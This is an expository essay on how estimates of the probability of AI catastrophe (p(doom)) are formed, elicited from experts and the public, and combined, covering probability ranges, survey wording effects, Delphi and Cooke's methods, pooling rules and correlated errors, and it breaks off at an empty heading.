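A recent argument against exact p(doom) figures assumes Bayes' rule and reasoners with unlimited computing power. In this argument, a probability is *canonical* if the available evidence would lead people with different reasonable theories to nearly the same number. The risk of an asteroid impact is canonical even for a planet that has never been hit, because astronomers agree about gravity and can track asteroids. The risk of an unprecedented AI catastrophe is supposed to be *non-canonical*, because people disagree about what would cause it and nothing they can observe beforehand would settle the disagreement.

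Suppose two people agree that the risk is 50% if a dangerous theory of AI is true and 1% if a safe theory is true. One starts with 90% credence in the dangerous theory and the other with 10%, so their total estimates are 45.1% and 5.9%. If both theories predict everything before the catastrophe equally well, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and no evidence before then changes either estimate. Econometricians would say that the data only *partially identify* the risk. The data are compatible with any risk from 1% to 50%, and each person's estimate within that range depends on their prior.

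That reasoning is valid, but it applies only to theories that make the same predictions. An audit for hidden abilities could help distinguish many dangerous theories from safe ones.

Some of the more technical claims are weaker:

- The argument holds that the same evidence can push the two people in opposite directions. This can't happen with two fully specified theories, because both people would use the same likelihood ratio. It can happen if "the dangerous theory" is a bundle of theories that they weight differently.
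- It then treats the gap between them as a random walk and says that the time to agreement grows "superexponentially" as the share of evidence that widens the gap approaches one half. The growth is slower than that. If the gap is ten equal steps and 40% of observations widen it, it closes after 50 observations on average. At 49% it takes 500. Nobody has measured the share for AI.
- It derives priors from how briefly a theory can be written as a computer program, which depends on the programming language. The cost of translating between languages limits how far two such priors can differ. But an upper limit doesn't show that the priors of actual forecasters are far apart.
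- It also objects that no program could correctly sort every possible future into those with and without a "permanent" loss, because a recovery might always come later. A probability doesn't require such a program. No finite number of tosses can show that a fair coin has landed heads for the last time, yet the probability that it ever stops landing heads is zero. And some estimates, such as Hubinger's, have a deadline.

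The argument is therefore a good reason to give a range when rival theories actually predict the same observations. Its proposed remedy is for proponents of the rival theories to agree in advance on an event that would precede a catastrophe, and on which way that event should move their estimates.

### When the argument behind a number may be wrong

Doubts about an estimate's own reasoning can matter more than the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability assumes that the calculation is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

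P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. The possibility of error then adds one in a million to the probability, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flaw may even be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper faced the scrutiny that top journals attract.

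Particle physics offers a more extreme case. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a disaster caused by black holes at the Large Hadron Collider. Suppose there were a one in a trillion chance that the physics behind this figure was wrong, and a one in a trillion chance of disaster if the physics was wrong. The probability of disaster would then be about 10⁻²⁴, which is ten thousand trillion times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰ but still far too small to worry about.

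A one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed hardly changes an estimate of 10%, but the arguments behind p(doom) figures are much less secure than that. Someone might think that the argument for their 10% estimate has an even chance of being sound, and that if it isn't, the risk could be anything from 0% to 20%. Their overall estimate would then be between 5% and 15%. Allowing for error lowers estimates near 100%. If Yampolskiy's argument had a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case were 10%, his estimate of 99.99% would fall to about 95.5%.

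The formula still requires judgement, because someone has to estimate how likely the argument is to fail and how likely a catastrophe is if it does. If the evidence supports only ranges for those two numbers, the total probability should also be a range.

### Choosing with a range

Suppose a government values the harm from an AI catastrophe at $1 trillion and can prevent it with certainty for $40 billion. If the government puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.1% and 20%, doing nothing has an expected cost of between $1 billion and $200 billion. The two options have the same expected cost if the probability is 4%.

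Under *maximin expected value*, the government judges each option by its worst expected value across the set of probabilities. Paying costs $40 billion whatever the probability, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $200 billion at worst, so the government pays. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes AI agents that plan by a version of this rule.

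Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, allows any option that has the best expected value under at least one probability in the set. Doing nothing is best below 4% and paying is best above it, so the government may do either. Levi adds further tests, based on the decision-maker's values, for choosing among the allowed options.

Walley prefers a rule that excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the set. Seamus Bradley, a philosopher who has applied sets of probabilities to climate decisions, describes this rule as more permissive than Levi's. Suppose the government could also spend $30 billion to halve the risk. This would be better than full prevention only if the probability is below 2%, and better than doing nothing only if it is above 6%. It is therefore never the best of the three options, so Levi's rule excludes it. Walley's rule allows it because neither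 alternative is better at every probability in the range.

Both kinds of rule have a drawback. In this example, maximin leads to the same choice as a credence of 20%, so the most worried committee member's estimate determines the decision. Levi's rule gives no answer for any prevention cost between $1 billion and $200 billion, and an official who has to decide may want one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that having to decide on limited evidence is normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large trials to rely on, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting.

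### Objections to ranges

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with ranges is satisfactory. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow is 10% to 80%, and they know they will be offered two bets in a row. One is against rain, and wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains. The other is on rain, and wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. The bet against rain has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and the bet on rain between −$7.50 and $10. Levi's rule permits this person to refuse both bets, and maximin requires them to refuse both if they consider the bets one at a time. Yet accepting both guarantees a profit of $5. Anyone with an exact credence would accept at least one, since the bet against rain is favourable below 60% and the bet on rain is favourable above 40%.

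The person could use the midpoint of the range, 45%, but Elga replies that this brings back the exact number the range was meant to avoid. They could instead plan to accept the second bet if they refuse the first. Elga objects that someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat a bet differently because they turned down an earlier one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers found a rule for ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga acknowledged it in a correction to his paper. It also reports that Bradley and Katie Steele think refusing both is permissible, and that the rule forbidding it gives odd results in other cases.

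Elga does identify a practical drawback of ranges, which is that people who use them need to consider related decisions together. A government setting an annual budget can do that more easily than a series of ministers who each see one proposal. But his argument doesn't support any particular p(doom). He leaves open whether two rational people with the same evidence can have different exact credences, so his argument doesn't rule out either 5% or 15%.

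Ranges also have a stranger problem, called *dilation*. Suppose you know nothing about a claim, so your credence in it is 0% to 100%. A friend who knows whether it is true paints over both sides of a fair coin, then writes the correct answer, "true" or "false", on the heads side and the other word on the tails side. After your friend tosses the coin, but before you look, your credence in heads is 50%. If you then see "true", the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your credence in heads becomes 0% to 100%. The same happens if you see "false". You know in advance that looking will widen your credence from 50% to the full range, which makes it tempting not to look.

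Defenders reply that the word on the coin is relevant to heads for anyone whose credence in the claim isn't exactly 50%. Members of a real committee who disagreed about the claim would also disagree about heads after seeing the coin, without any of them making a mistake. The result is still unwelcome, even with this explanation. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation* examines whether a different updating rule, or limits on which sets of probabilities are reasonable, could avoid the result.

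A range of 0% to 100% also prevents learning. It stays the same after any evidence that is possible under both hypotheses, because Bayes' rule can't change a probability of 0 or 1. Evidence can move a narrower range. For example, nine independent audit discoveries, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would turn a range of 0.1% to 20% into one of about 95% to 99.98%.

Critics also ask why the range should start at 0.1% rather than 0.05%. If the evidence can't justify an exact probability, it presumably can't justify two exact endpoints either. The problem is worse for existential risk because these probabilities have no natural bounds, as titotal observes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Someone guessing Tanzania's population knows that it is well below 20 billion, but nothing similar limits how small the probability of extinction could be.

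The usual reply is that a range is a model of belief and only needs to be as exact as the decision requires. In the $40 billion safeguard example, moving the lower end to 0.05% or the upper end to 25% doesn't change the decision under either maximin or Levi's rule, because 4% is still inside the range. The endpoints matter when they are close to the point where the decision changes, and then people do have to argue about them.

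The problem of scoring ranges is harder to fix. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no rule that scores ranges with a single number can be strictly proper, whereas the Brier score is strictly proper for exact credences. A forecasting contest therefore can't reward honest ranges the way it rewards honest single numbers.

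## How estimates are elicited, and whether the wording makes the number

Someone who believes AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction should answer "1 in 20" when a questionnaire asks for odds. If the format changes their answer a lot, they probably had no settled belief of 5% beforehand. Researchers collect estimates in ways that range from a single questionnaire to months of discussion, and a few have tested how much the wording alone changes the answers.

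### A plain survey

In a plain survey, researchers choose a group of people, send them questions once and summarise the replies. Respondents work alone, and nobody asks them to defend or revise their estimates.

The best-known survey of this kind on AI catastrophe dates from October 2023, when the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group had 18,459 working addresses, offered participants $50 and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned questions about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

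| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

A journalist could report the same 1,321 answers as "AI researchers say 5%", using the median (the middle answer), or "AI researchers say one in six", using the mean (the average). The mean is higher because a minority of researchers are very worried.

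The loss-of-control wording produced an incoherent result. Extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be more probable than the general case. Yet its median estimate was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Different people answered the two questions, but the means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 survey also produced medians of 5% and 10%. Mentioning a mechanism probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

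Adding a 100-year deadline lowered the mean by less than two points. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

Nearly all respondents also answered a broader question. Grace and colleagues asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as an example of the worst. The mean for extremely bad outcomes was 9%, and the median was again 5%. Because this question assumed that such machines will exist and also counted terrible outcomes other than extinction, the mean should have been at least 16.2%. Having to leave room for good outcomes seems to have lowered the mean.

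Wording had a larger effect on dates. When the researchers asked for the year by which such machines would have a 50% chance of existing, the combined answer was 17 years away. When they asked for the probability that the machines would exist within a given number of years, the 50% point was 34 years away. Asking about all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116, even though an occupation seems to consist only of tasks. Any p(doom) with a deadline, such as Hubinger's, depends partly on a date of this kind.

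An open question gives a different impression. According to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI, and 3% named existential risk. That is consistent with a median estimate of 5%, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about harms that are already happening. In the AI Impacts survey itself, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

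The 2023 answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but in July 2025 Grace was still telling readers of *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025) to expect the results soon.

### Percentages and odds

Rewording the extinction question changed the researchers' median by a factor of two at most. A survey of the public produced a far larger change. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the survey alongside the XPT, its 2022 tournament on existential risk. The 912 respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post by Bridget Williams and the institute.

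When the institute asked for percentages, the graduates gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of known odds, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. These were lower than the first estimates by factors of 750,000 and 600,000.

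The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. People may associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, where most numbers lie between 5 and 95. Or they may have seen lightning strikes among the examples and inferred that a sensible answer would be tiny. An experiment with four groups could separate the two effects by asking for percentages or odds, each with and without examples of rare events.

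Most respondents probably had no number in mind and took one from the format of the question. Having something to compare their answers with did not clearly make the lower estimates more accurate. An estimate of 1 in 15 million is hard to defend because it covers extinction from every cause, while Ord gives about one in a million for an asteroid catastrophe alone. It would also make humans roughly a thousand times safer than a typical mammal species.

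Estimates of very small probabilities are generally unstable. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute describes two opposite errors. People mostly treat the probability of very unlikely events as zero, but they give the same events too much weight once someone asks about them. A survey about extinction has to ask about it, so it may raise the estimates it is supposed to measure. The institute planned to look for better formats.

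How experts would respond to the odds format is unknown. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected a smaller effect in the tournament because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another reader replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If the experts' 3% for extinction caused by AI fell by three orders of magnitude instead of six, it would be 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000.

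AI Impacts' *FAQ* offers several reasons to think that AI researchers mean what they say:

- A researcher whose real estimate was 0.0001% would presumably type 0% or 1%, so it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%.
- Many researchers gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if those answers were also failed attempts to write tiny numbers.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. If comparing AI with other rare events lowered estimates, they should have given lower ones.

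The reply about typing 0% or 1% is weak, because the graduates gave 5% and people from the same sample later chose 1 in 15 million. The evidence from researchers who had thought about the subject is better, though even they may not have compared the risk with rare events such as lightning strikes. AI Impacts also notes that it knows of only one experiment showing the effect, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable. A future survey could easily test whether the format changes researchers' answers by giving half of them the odds format.

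### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds without learning who gave which answer. After each round, the organisers show them the spread of answers and the reasons given, and the experts may revise their answers. They can therefore learn from one another without deferring to whoever is most senior or talks the most.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025, the experts rated up to 24 risks from AI, skipping those outside their expertise. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. In October and again in November, they saw histograms of the answers and anonymous comments, and could change their ratings. The researchers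 pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, which may also have made the experts less likely to change them.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if organisations carry on as they are. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. When the experts assumed instead that governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the estimates fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and from about 17% to 9% for AI misalignment.

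"Catastrophic" covered much more here than the outcome in the AI Impacts survey. These figures are therefore less alarming than they look next to that survey's 5%, which had no deadline. More than a million deaths would count, as would financial losses above $100 billion or the collapse of democratic norms worldwide. Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion of damage. The LEAP survey's definition requires more than 10% of people to die, which is over 800 million. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a stricter threshold of this kind gave probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

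The threshold was also chosen partly for convenience. The team first set the financial limit at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause that much damage every year. The level below catastrophic still stopped at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit no level on the scale. The team concedes that small changes to the scale could push individual risks above or below 10%. The choice of average also matters, since the published figures are means, and in the AI Impacts survey the mean was three times the median.

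The study also does not give a probability that at least one of the catastrophes will happen. If 18 risks each had a 10% probability and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If the same failures caused most of them, the chance could be little more than 10%. The categories also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

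MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, gives as a takeaway that 18 of the 24 areas "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes". The underlying paper more carefully describes its percentages as summaries of what the experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies. It also reports that, even after three rounds, the experts disagreed most about the probability of the worst outcomes.

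### The IDEA protocol and Cooke's method

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* credits conservation biologists with important innovations in getting estimates from experts. One procedure they use is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studies the question alone and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values and a best estimate. A facilitator shows the group everyone's answers without names, and the experts discuss the evidence and what the question means. Each expert then privately gives a new estimate, and the facilitator combines these with a formula, so the experts don't have to agree.

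The discussion could fix some of the problems described above. Experts in the MIT study might have learned that one was picturing a financial loss and another a million deaths. But discussion can also make a group more confident without making it more accurate.

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked on the safety of nuclear and other technologies, developed a method that gives experts different weights. It has four steps:

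1. The analyst collects test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, but the experts don't.
2. For each test question and each question of real interest, experts give a value they think the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
3. The analyst scores each expert on the test questions for calibration and for how narrow their ranges are.
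4. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, and usually gives no weight to anyone whose calibration is too poor.

The three values divide the possible answers into four bands. A well-calibrated expert should find 5% of the true answers in the lowest band, 45% in each of the middle bands and 5% in the highest. To measure the departure from this pattern, the analyst calculates

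D = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p),

where N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers in a band, p is the share that should be there, and Σ means adding up the four bands. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a D at least this large by luck.

Suppose there are 20 test questions, so the ideal counts of true answers in the four bands are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert with counts of 1, 8, 10 and 1 has a D of about 0.2 and a calibration score of about 0.97. An overconfident expert, whose ranges are too narrow, might have counts of 5, 5, 5 and 5. This expert would have a D of about 20 and a score of about 0.0001, and so almost no influence on the result, regardless of reputation.

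None of the well-known estimates of AI catastrophe comes from the IDEA protocol or Cooke's method. The XPT came closest to IDEA, because its participants made forecasts, discussed them and revised them. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes four months of discussion with incentives to share the best arguments.

Cooke's method would be harder to adapt. It suits quantities, such as how fast a valve leaks, better than the probability of a single event. It also needs test questions that resemble the real one. An analyst could ask AI experts about the cost of training a model or its score on an exam. The overconfident expert in the example would rightly lose influence, but being well calibrated about computing costs doesn't show that someone deserves more influence over a p(doom).

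### Predicting how other people will vote

An estimate can also be misreported. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's panelists descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would then choose each one as closest to reality. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

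Three experts with very different beliefs could all have answered 23%. The first is certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" anyway. The second sees a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. The third sees a 90% chance that a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid" and a 10% chance that half will. Their probabilities that at least half the panel will choose "rapid" are 0%, 23% and 10%, respectively.

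Asking about a future vote gives forecasters a result to be scored against when the scenario's description is too loose to be simply true or false. But their answers measure the share of votes they expect the scenario to get, not the probability they assign to it. After readers pointed this out in November 2025, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The mistake could easily have affected estimates of catastrophe, because LEAP's experts also estimate the risk separately for slow and rapid progress, and anyone who used the 23% to combine those estimates would have treated a vote share as a probability.

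### Who answers

Who is asked can change a result more than most changes of wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers put a version of the AI Impacts question to the audience at a Harvard event before it began, the mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers. People who come to hear about AI risk are probably more worried than average, but the organisers had also changed the wording, offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked more than two years after the researchers were surveyed. At the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, whose guests included leaders of the AI safety community, the 59 attendees who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100.

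The MIT Delphi study had a similar problem in a milder form. Saeri and colleagues looked for people with experience in AI risk or governance, and let experts nominate themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people they invited through channels they could track, 163 (20%) took part. Between 34 and 163 people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a given risk rated it. Someone who thinks a risk is imaginary is unlikely to become an expert on it, and the team accepts that its experts may be more concerned than others in the field. Dropout was modest, with 79% completing all three rounds.

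In the XPT, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement. The work was demanding, and one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast. The experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, as the comment suggests, or unusually conscientious. We can't tell which way the dropouts moved the median without knowing why they left.

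Community ties are another possible source of bias. About 42% of the XPT's experts, but only 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long promoted work on existential risk. Attendees may have absorbed high estimates from friends in the movement. They may also have joined because they already found the arguments convincing, in which case their ties to it don't discredit their estimates.

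In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This may be because learning the arguments about AI risk made people worried, or because people who were already worried sought them out.

The AI Impacts survey is better protected against these biases because its invitations went to a whole population of researchers and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the extinction questions. But 85% of the researchers the invitations reached never took part. The response rate alone can't rule out that all of them would have answered below 5%, in which case about nine in ten researchers would hold that view.

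AI Impacts' strongest evidence against such a bias is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5%. Worried specialists therefore can't have produced the headline figure by answering in large numbers. However, the questionnaire's example of "very little" was "I can't remember thinking about this." A person in that position who writes 5% has answered honestly, but probably didn't hold that judgement before the survey.

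## How many estimates are combined into one

The median and the mean are both *pooling rules*, formulas that combine several people's probabilities into one. For the same AI Impacts answers, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Other rules would have given other figures, and mathematicians have proved that no rule has every property a group might want.

### Four rules

Suppose four people put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The *arithmetic mean*, or ordinary average, of their estimates is 15.3%. The *median* is 5.5%, because with an even number of estimates it is the midpoint of the middle two.

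The *geometric mean of odds* is about 1 to 30.7, or a probability of 3.2%. The four probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 999, 1 to 99, 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. Their product is 1 to 890,109, and the mean is the fourth root of that.

*Extremizing* moves a pooled estimate further from 50% by raising its odds to a power greater than 1. Squaring odds of 1 to 30.7 gives about 1 to 943, or 0.1%. The highest of the four results is more than a hundred times the lowest, even though all four combine the same individual estimates.

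The rules also respond differently when one person's answer changes or drops out.

| Rule | All four people | 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 0.1% becomes 0% | Without the 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 15.28% | 15.25% | 15.25% | 3.7% |
| Median | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 3.2% | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean, odds squared | 0.1% | 0.003% | 0% | 0.01% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest estimate. The geometric mean is very sensitive to the smallest estimate, which is a problem because tiny estimates depend heavily on how researchers ask for them, as the survey of graduates showed.

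A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0%, unless someone else answers 100%, in which case the calculation multiplies zero by infinity and gives no result. This would happen with the AI Impacts survey, whose answers, as Kauk notes, ran from 0% to 100%. An analyst could replace the zeros with a small number, but the pooled estimate depends on which number they choose. In the example, replacing 0% with 1% gives a pooled estimate of 5.5%, and replacing it with 0.01% gives 1.8%.

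### Merging events and learning from evidence

Suppose two forecasters both put the risk of existential catastrophe at 10%. One divides this into 9% for extinction and 1% for disempowerment without extinction, and the other reverses those figures. Averaging their estimates gives 5% for each outcome, and the two still add up to 10%.

With three outcomes, the geometric rule takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then scales the results to add up to 100%. (With two outcomes, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of odds.) Here the means are 3%, 3% and 90%, which scale to 3.125%, 3.125% and 93.75%. The pooled risk of catastrophe is therefore 6.25%, even though both forecasters said 10%. If the analyst had asked only about catastrophe, the same rule would have given 10%. Elkin and Pettigrew, in *Opinion Pooling* (2024), give a similar example in which dividing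 rain into heavy and light changes the pooled probability that it stays dry.

Medians can fail in the same way. If three people each estimate a 9% risk but each attribute all of it to a different cause, the median is 0% for every cause and 9% for the total.

The geometric rule does better when new evidence arrives. Suppose two people whose estimates are 10% and 50% learn that the auditors in the earlier example have found hidden abilities, and they agree that this finding has a likelihood ratio of 3.

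- With the geometric rule, pooling first gives 25%, and the evidence raises that to 50%. Updating first gives 25% and 75%, which also pool to 50%.
- With the mean, pooling first gives 30%, and the evidence raises that to about 56%. Updating first gives 25% and 75%, which average 50%.

So a committee that averages its members' estimates could report 56% or 50% from the same opinions and audit. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) points out that someone could influence the result by choosing when to release the information. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) proved that, under some technical conditions, only the geometric rule always gives the same result whether members combine their estimates before or after learning the information.

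We might want a rule for combining estimates to meet three conditions: the group keeps any opinions that its members all share, its probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and the result is always the same whether members update on new evidence before or after pooling. Elkin and Pettigrew use two older theorems to show that a rule can meet all three only by giving one person all the weight. János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and separately Kevin McConway, proved that only averaging with fixed weights meets the first two conditions. Albert Madansky had proved in 1964 that a weighted average meets the third only if one person has all the weight.

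The first theorem applies only when there are at least three possible outcomes, so the geometric mean of odds can meet every condition for a yes-or-no question about doom. The conditions conflict when people distinguish extinction from disempowerment, or one cause from another, as most careful surveys do.

The inconsistency in the audit example comes from keeping the two people's weights equal after one has predicted the evidence better than the other, so the mean itself may not be at fault. If the auditors' discovery had a 60% chance with a catastrophe coming and a 20% chance without, as in the earlier example, then the person at 50% had given the discovery a 40% chance and the person at 10% had given it 24%. Elkin and Pettigrew suggest that whoever better predicted the evidence should have more influence afterwards. If the weights change in proportion to those predictions, they go from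 equal to 62.5% and 37.5%. The weighted average of the two updated estimates, 75% and 25%, is then about 56%, exactly the result of pooling before updating.

Fixed weights also prevent a group from listening mainly to virologists about engineered diseases and mainly to computer scientists about loss of control. But Dietrich and List show that averaging with different weights for different events can produce probabilities that don't sum correctly.

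### When two people at 10% should make a group at 55%

Extremizing can move a group's estimate outside the range of its members' estimates. According to Dietrich and List, this can make sense when each member has different information, because the group then has more information than any one member. If everyone has the same information and arrives at 10%, the group has no reason to move from 10%.

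Suppose two people each estimate the risk at 1% before looking into AI. Each then finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 10%, which takes a likelihood ratio of 11. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the original odds of 1 to 99 by 121 and arrive at 55%. But if both people started at 50% and separate evidence brought each down to 10%, the two pieces together would give odds of 1 to 81, or about 1.2%.

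Squaring the odds gives the second answer, but it assumes that people started at 50%, and the starting point is one of the main things in dispute about AI catastrophe. Someone who extremizes a set of low p(doom) figures is therefore assuming that evidence moved people down from 50%. The people giving these figures are also unlikely to have much separate evidence, since most of them have read the same arguments and watched the same AI systems improve.

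### Shared errors

The usual reason for pooling is that people's mistakes cancel out. Suppose each of n people makes an error with variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The variance of the sum is n σ² from the individual errors plus n(n − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If the errors in people's estimates are independent, the variance of the average shrinks towards zero as the group grows. If the errors are positively correlated, the variance never falls below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors and σ² is the variance of each person's error.

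Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, provides a realistic value for ρ. He examined 40 panels of experts who had given ranges for 586 quantities with known answers. He recorded where each true answer fell within each expert's range, and found that these positions had an average correlation of 0.39 between experts on the same panel.

Suppose 100 experts each have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of their mean is 1 point. If the correlation between any two experts' errors is 0.39, it is 6.3 points, and adding a million more experts would reduce it only to 6.2. At that correlation, the mean of any number of experts is less accurate than the mean of three independent ones.

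Nobody can measure the correlation for p(doom) this way, because there are no known answers to calculate errors from. It could easily be higher than 0.39. Medians improved accuracy on the XPT's short-run questions, but no pooling rule will correct the mistake if everyone has overlooked the same route to disaster, or the same reason disaster won't happen.

Cooke also found that averaging experts' best guesses was barely better than picking an expert at random. Some guesses were wrong by many orders of magnitude, and these dominated the averages. Across the 40 panels, the averaged guesses had a mean error of about 23,000 times the true value, compared with 6.3 times for each panel's best-calibrated expert. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) uses simulations to show that averages of such errors may never converge as the group grows.

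A probability can't be wrong by more than 100 percentage points, so averaging p(doom) figures avoids this problem. The problem remains when averaging estimates of the quantities people use to reach those figures, such as how much computing power human-level AI would need.

### The agreement of 241 language models

In Cooke's data, agreement among experts didn't predict how well their panel would do. Kauk's November 2026 study of language models is a clear case of agreement that provides little evidence. The 241 models' answers were mostly between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10% and a mean of 10.2%, so choosing the mean or the median hardly changes the combined estimate.

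The standard deviation of the models' answers was 4.6 percentage points. Treating them as 241 independent measurements would give a standard error of 0.3 points, and someone could report the risk as 10.2%, give or take about 0.6 points. That margin would be reasonable for the average answer from language models of this kind, but badly misleading for the risk itself, because the spread between answers reflects only the errors that the models don't share. For example, if each answer had an error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, the answers would show the same spread of 4.6 points, but the error of their mean would have a standard deviation of about 8.9 points.

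The correlation is probably high. The models came from 33 developers, an average of about seven each, and some of their explanations cited human opinion. In 88% of answers, the cause given was loss of control over AI. Estimates varied less among models released from March 2026 onwards, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 5.5 among older models. Kauk suggests that the newer models may share more training data, including published estimates, or have similar alignment methods.

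The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable, so the answers weren't simply copies of one number. The higher estimates might reflect a better understanding of the danger, or more training on writing by people who worry about it. Kauk proposes testing whether the estimates persist when developers withhold published estimates from training. Until someone runs that test, the 241 answers add little to the human opinions from which the models learned, and a reader who counted both would count some of those opinions twice.

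### Bates's calculation

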